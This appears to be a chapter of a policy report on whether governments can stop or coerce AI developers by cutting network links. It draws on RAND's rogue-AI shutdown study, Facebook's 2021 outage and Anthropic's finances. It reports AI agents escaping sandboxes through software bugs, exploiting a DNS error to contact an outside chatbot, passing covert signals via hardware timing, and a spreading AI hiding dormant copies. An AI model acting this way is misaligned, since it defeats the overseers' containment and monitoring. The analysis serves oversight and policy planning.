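*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the think tank RAND, examines a more extreme case, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens catastrophe. Vermeer considers whether the United States could shut down the global internet on its own by any of three methods.

The first is a global route withdrawal. The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, reach the whole internet through free peering with each other. If they all withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of these carriers are probably based outside the United States, and monitoring systems might automatically undo the withdrawal. Vermeer also considers attacking the certificates that some networks use to verify routes, but too few networks use them for this to work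 well.

The second target is DNS, the directory that matches domain names to numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only about a day after the root servers shut down. Vermeer thinks disrupting DNS may be the more feasible method, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses it needed could keep communicating without DNS.

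The third method is to disconnect internet exchanges and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. The rest could still use satellites, smaller exchanges and private fiber.

All three methods would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organize that work without the internet. Vermeer concludes that none of the methods he considers is likely to be reliable.

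He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centers or network segmentation (dividing a network so that trouble in one part can't spread), so his pessimism about shutting down the whole internet doesn't imply that isolating two known buildings would fail. He suggests that if authorities could identify specific targets, they might prefer to cut the power to a group of data centers. His point about private fiber does apply to Fairwater, because disabling every public exchange would leave the AI WAN intact.

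### A firm that obeys and an AI that has spread

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say it would be relatively straightforward technically to shut down AI that runs only in data centers. They are unsure whether anyone could shut it down if it has spread to personal computers.

Many of the objections from Brown and RAND concern an AI that has spread. Such an AI could hide its location, find new routes through machines it had taken over and restart from a forgotten copy. A company that obeys the law won't do any of this. Its staff can identify the buildings, unplug the cables and tell officials if they find a cable they missed.

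Other problems could arise even if the company cooperated. Its service may run in many countries, its links may serve other customers, and its records may contain mistakes. These problems would delay a cutoff and make it more expensive, but a company that wanted to comply could avoid most of them by switching off its own service.

The developer that refuses to pause its research falls between these two cases. The government can find its main sites and punish its managers, but can't rely on the managers for a complete list of links. If the AI tried to escape, it could send out a copy of itself through a missed fiber, and no later cut would stop that copy. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that shutting off power is unlikely to work against an AI that can move to new machines faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and cutting fiber has the same limit.

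*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers, which operators can quickly reset, for accidents such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. If an AI resists, the paper recommends escalating from isolating particular systems to dividing or shutting down networks. It also recommends that the authorities remove the threat before restoring any connection, because the AI may have left dormant copies that could restart.

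That advice makes coercion harder. If officials also feared the developer's AI, they would want to search for hidden copies before restoring the connection, so they could not honestly promise a reconnection date in return for compliance.

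## What a disconnected AI developer would lose and what it would keep

No government has yet disconnected a large AI developer's data centers, but on 4 October 2021 Facebook, now called Meta, accidentally cut its own data centers off from the internet and from each other. The outage lasted almost six hours and also took down WhatsApp and Instagram, according to ThousandEyes' *4 reasons Facebook went down so badly last week*. The outage shows which parts of a technology company stop working when only the network fails.

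### How Facebook cut itself off

Facebook (2021) published a detailed account the next day. The company had large data centers that stored data and did the computing, and smaller facilities that connected to the outside internet. A private backbone of tens of thousands of miles of fiber joined them all. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the backbone's capacity took down every connection in it. An audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

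The smaller facilities also housed Facebook's DNS servers. Facebook had set the servers to withdraw their routes whenever they couldn't reach the data centers, since that usually meant a fault in the local connection. This time none of them could reach the data centers, so they all withdrew their routes at once. The servers still worked, but nobody could contact them. Cloudflare wrote in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centers.

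Engineers could not repair the fault remotely because the separate network they kept for emergencies was also down. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools they would have used to find the problem. Other staff lost email and internal messaging, and their digital badges stopped opening office doors, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). Facebook did not mention badges in its account. It attributed the delay at the data centers to security measures that made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even for someone standing next to them.

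Restarting was slow too, because Facebook brought the load back gradually. Individual data centers were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the services again. Facebook had practiced recovering from the loss of a whole region, but never from the loss of the whole backbone.

The computers had power throughout, but the company could not reach them. A similar failure could stop an AI developer's research as well as its sales. OpenAI had a related failure in December 2024, when a new monitoring system overloaded the software that manages its clusters of machines. Services inside the clusters relied on that software to find each other. Willison's *OpenAI postmortem* quotes the company's explanation that stored addresses kept things running for a while, but expired over the next 20 minutes, and services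 began to fail. A data center that depends on name servers in another city could fail in much the same way after a cutoff.

A developer can prepare for disconnection by keeping name servers, login systems and copies of its software in each building, and by making sure that the doors open without a connection to headquarters. Surprise therefore matters a great deal to a government that wants to stop research. But to coerce a developer, a government has to tell it what will happen if it refuses, and that warning gives the developer time to prepare.

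### OpenAI takes its training offline

OpenAI has already done much of this preparation, for a different reason. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out through an internal service that fetched software packages from outside. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other also left messages on the same service, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

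On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, were still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026)). Many other jobs had to wait until the company moved them to more secure environments (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). A developer that has never worked offline would probably need weeks to prepare for it, though perhaps less time than OpenAI, which was building barriers strong enough to contain its own models.

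The barriers failed again on 20 September. An agent working on a training task that involved searching for information found a mistake in the DNS setup and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

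OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the policy. 日本時事新聞 describes three layers of isolation: a sandbox that limits what each model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary around the entire cluster. In *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, Kitson (2026) reports that models that need to search the web during training use a stored copy.

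This is strong evidence that a developer can train a leading model without the internet. The research environment can also support large-scale automated work. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

But training is only part of research. OpenAI's staff use new models in their daily work before public release, outside the isolated environment, where the models can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. If a developer's AI does much of its research this way, a cutoff could interrupt that research even while training continued. The severity of the interruption would depend on whether the code was in the same building as the chips.

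OpenAI's September pause was also the reverse of a cutoff, since it stopped research on the strongest models for 11 days while the company kept selling. OpenAI evidently found that acceptable when it could choose when to stop and resume. A government that asked for a pause of similar length, with a clear end, would be asking for much less than one that wanted the research to stop for good.

### What a sealed building still needs

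A disconnected data center needs power, cooling and spare parts, which arrive by wire, pipe and truck. It also needs people on site. Researchers normally log in from offices, so after a cutoff some would have to work at the data center. Automated research reduces this need, because a few people in the building could instruct thousands of agents.

Safety systems could be a bigger problem. OpenAI has a central system called Control Room that checks whether models have permission to run and can stop the output of any research job within 35 seconds of an order. Frontier models used for research also stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable. A cut cable could therefore halt research automatically if Control Room were on the other side of the cut, much as Facebook's DNS servers took themselves offline. It is unclear whether OpenAI runs Control Room in one place or in every data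 center. A developer that expected a cutoff could install a local copy or remove the check.

Kitson reports that OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing need external connections. A government that cut every link to such a site might therefore leave staff unable to monitor models that were still running. In OpenAI's tests, which used hundreds of billions of tokens, some models escaped their sandboxes through software bugs, and others sent signals between supposedly isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. Cutting the fiber would keep such an escape inside the building, but it might delay its discovery.

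After a cutoff, each site could use only the models and data it already had, unless the developer moved files by road. The 700-mile trip between Microsoft's two Fairwater sites takes perhaps 12 hours by car. Ten drives of 20 terabytes each would fit in a backpack, and moving them in 12 hours would average 37 gigabits per second. The delay is too long for joint training but short enough for delivering a finished model. To keep results inside, the government would have to guard the doors as well as control the cables. The 2009 order against 3FN came closer to this because it suspended the company's access passes.

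### The price of a day offline

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A developer of that size could lose about $185 million in sales for each day it was disconnected.

| | Total | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $185 million |
| Operating expenses, same quarter | $17.5 billion | $190 million |
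| Payments due under spending commitments in the following 12 months | $69.8 billion | $191 million |
| Largest fine for defying an emergency order under the AI Kill Switch Act | – | $20 million |

Most of the revenue would stop as soon as requests could no longer reach the models. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Applying that share to third-quarter revenue, the loss would be about $146 million a day. Subscribers pay in advance, so the rest would last until they canceled or demanded refunds.

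At $185 million a day, the developer in the earlier example would have reason to meet the $5 billion demand if it expected the cutoff to last more than 27 days, rather than 50. This estimate still leaves out the loss of customers who move to a competitor permanently, which could cost more than the outage itself. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers could go back to one of its older models, but a complete cutoff would leave them without any of its models.

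A year of maximum fines under the AI Kill Switch Act would total $7.3 billion, about what Anthropic earned in 40 days. The orders in the bill could give the government more leverage than the fines. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to throttle a model instead of shutting it down. Officials could then choose how much of the $185 million a developer lost and raise the amount in steps, which is difficult to do by cutting a fiber cable. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill after the November election and before the next Congress begins, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

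### How long the cash would last

Anthropic could pay its bills for about 770 days without any customers if it kept spending at the third quarter's rate. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

That estimate is too generous, because lenders might withdraw the credit line during a fight with the government and the company has promised to spend much more on computing. Mowshowitz uses the original prospectus to put the money on hand at $131 billion. Adding all the payments due in the next 12 months to a year of operating expenses gives roughly $140 billion, although this counts a lot of the same computing twice. Even at that rate, $131 billion would last about 11 months. Losing $11 billion in revenue during a 60-day cutoff would be a serious loss but would not bankrupt the company.

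Anthropic's long-term commitments are a greater weakness. They total $895.4 billion, of which $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030, and some of the contracts require payment even if the company doesn't use the computers. Anthropic might escape part of the bill, because about $213.8 billion of the total is in deals with termination rights or unmet conditions. But revenue at the third quarter's rate would bring in only about $290 billion by the end of 2030, so the company is relying on rapid growth. If a cutoff led customers or investors to conclude that the growth was over, it could do much more damage than the lost days of sales.

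A younger developer with only enough cash to cover a month of wages and rent might give in to a credible threat of a 60-day cutoff. Cutoffs thus put the most pressure on weaker companies, which are probably not the ones whose research worries a government most.

### Does the research carry on?

A cutoff stops a developer's income immediately but may leave its research running for months. If so, it puts strong pressure on a company that depends on its sales but does little to restrain one whose automated research runs inside its own data centers. It might even speed up the research. If a developer uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, it could move the idle customer-serving chips to research after a cutoff, doubling the computing power available for that work.

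Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A disconnected developer whose managers believe this could willingly accept 60 days of lost sales in exchange for 60 days of faster research.

A disconnected developer would still have to pay for chips, wages and power. A company with Anthropic's cash could cover these bills for many months, and by then its research may have produced whatever the government wanted to prevent. The government could shorten that time by freezing the developer's bank accounts, as Brazil did with X. A freeze would make it harder to pay staff and electricity bills whether or not the network was connected, so it would be a better way to apply financial pressure than cutting the developer's fiber.

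A stronger reply is that results are worth little if the developer can't release them. A better model earns nothing until customers can reach it, and it loses value while competitors release their own. Some research also needs information from outside the developer. A developer learns from how customers use its models, and a drug or material designed by AI is unproven until a laboratory has tested it.

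Research on AI itself depends less on outside connections. A new training method may fit on a few pages, and an engineer can leave the building with the main idea memorized. More importantly, the developer can use the method internally to train a better model, then use that model to look for the next method, without sending any results outside. Disconnection would delay the research's value to investors, but that delay would not reassure a government worried about what the AI could become.

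This version of the argument assumes that the developer has prepared its buildings for a cutoff, keeps the necessary models and data in each of them, and either owns its data centers or has a host that will keep them running. Facebook's engineers, for example, could not log in on the first day. A developer spread across rented machines in 20 shared data centers would have a harder time than one with two large sites of its own. But if these conditions hold, a network cutoff would be a poor way to stop research.

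The government could use electricity meter readings to help judge which case it faced. Power use at Facebook's data centers fell when requests stopped arriving, so if a disconnected AI site kept drawing its usual power, its chips were probably doing other work. Officials could read the meter without the developer's cooperation, but they could not tell from it whether that work was the forbidden research.

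### What the country would lose

The developer's customers would suffer the first losses. They would lose the service but also stop paying for it, so their net loss would be whatever the service was worth to them above its price, plus the cost of the disruption. A firm that uses a model to draft emails can write them itself for a week, but a hospital that has built one into its appointment system, or a software company whose product sends every request to one, may no longer have a manual process to fall back on.

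Customers could switch to a competitor only if the competitor had chips to spare. According to its accounts, Anthropic currently pays significantly more for computing bought at short notice than under multi-year contracts, which suggests that spare chips are scarce. Competitors would probably raise prices or turn some customers away. They could expand eventually, so the harm to customers should be greatest in the first weeks.

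A disconnection could affect government agencies more than Anthropic's federal revenue suggests. Federal contracts provide less than 1% of the company's revenue, but that share includes only what agencies pay it directly. Their contractors and software suppliers may also use Anthropic's models, and an agency might learn this only when something stopped working.

An outage also affects organizations with no connection to the service. During Facebook's outage, billions of devices kept requesting the addresses of its sites, which slowed or disrupted many organizations' networks. Bill Woodcock, who runs Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit that supports internet infrastructure, saw a 40% increase in stray DNS traffic worldwide (Krebs on Security (2021)). An AI service has fewer users than Facebook had, but software that depends on it may retry a failed request far more often than a person would.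 A cutoff in a shared cloud region could also disconnect cloud customers who had never used the developer's models.

Financial markets could react before any disconnection took place. Cloud companies, builders and landlords expect to receive Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments as income, and some of them have presumably borrowed against it. If investors thought the government might disconnect such a large customer for months, its suppliers' shares and debt would lose value as soon as the threat became public, and the government would face the consequences even if it never carried out the threat.

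### Whether the developer believes the threat

These losses determine how long the government can hold out. Let S be what the country loses for each day of the cutoff, and V the value the government places on compliance. As a rough rule, it will give up when its losses reach V, after V ÷ S days. A developer that knows this can use that figure for T, the length of the cutoff. The earlier test, p × L × T > C, then becomes

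p × V × (L ÷ S) > C.

The ratio L ÷ S is the developer's loss for each dollar the country loses. Suppose disconnection costs the developer $100 million a day and the country $250 million a day, and the government values compliance at $10 billion. The developer expects the government to relent after 40 days, when the country's losses would reach $10 billion. The developer would lose $4 billion by then, so it refuses a demand that would cost it $5 billion, even if it is certain the government will cut its connections.

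The government can improve its position by exempting the users it most needs to protect. If hospitals and agencies kept their access, the country's loss might fall to $150 million a day and the developer's to $90 million. The government could then keep the connection cut for about 67 days, which would cost the developer $6 billion, more than complying would. Iran's approved lists served a similar purpose during its second shutdown. But text needs so little bandwidth that a link left open for hospitals could also carry much of the developer's other business, unless someone checked who was using it.

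As customers find substitutes, the country's daily loss should fall, while the developer keeps losing the sales. A government that gets through the first few weeks may therefore be able to maintain the cutoff for much longer. The developer's best hope is that customer complaints and falling share prices will push the government to end the cutoff before then, so it has a strong incentive to make the first days as disruptive as possible, for example by refusing to help customers switch.

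V could also be very large. A government that feared a catastrophe would accept almost any economic loss, so the developer would have good reason to believe it would sustain a long cutoff. But that government would want the research to stop, and the research could continue during a cutoff. Ordering the machines switched off or cutting their power would work better. A network cutoff is a more suitable threat for smaller demands, such as an inspection or a limit on sales, but the less the government wants, the sooner the developer will expect it to give up.
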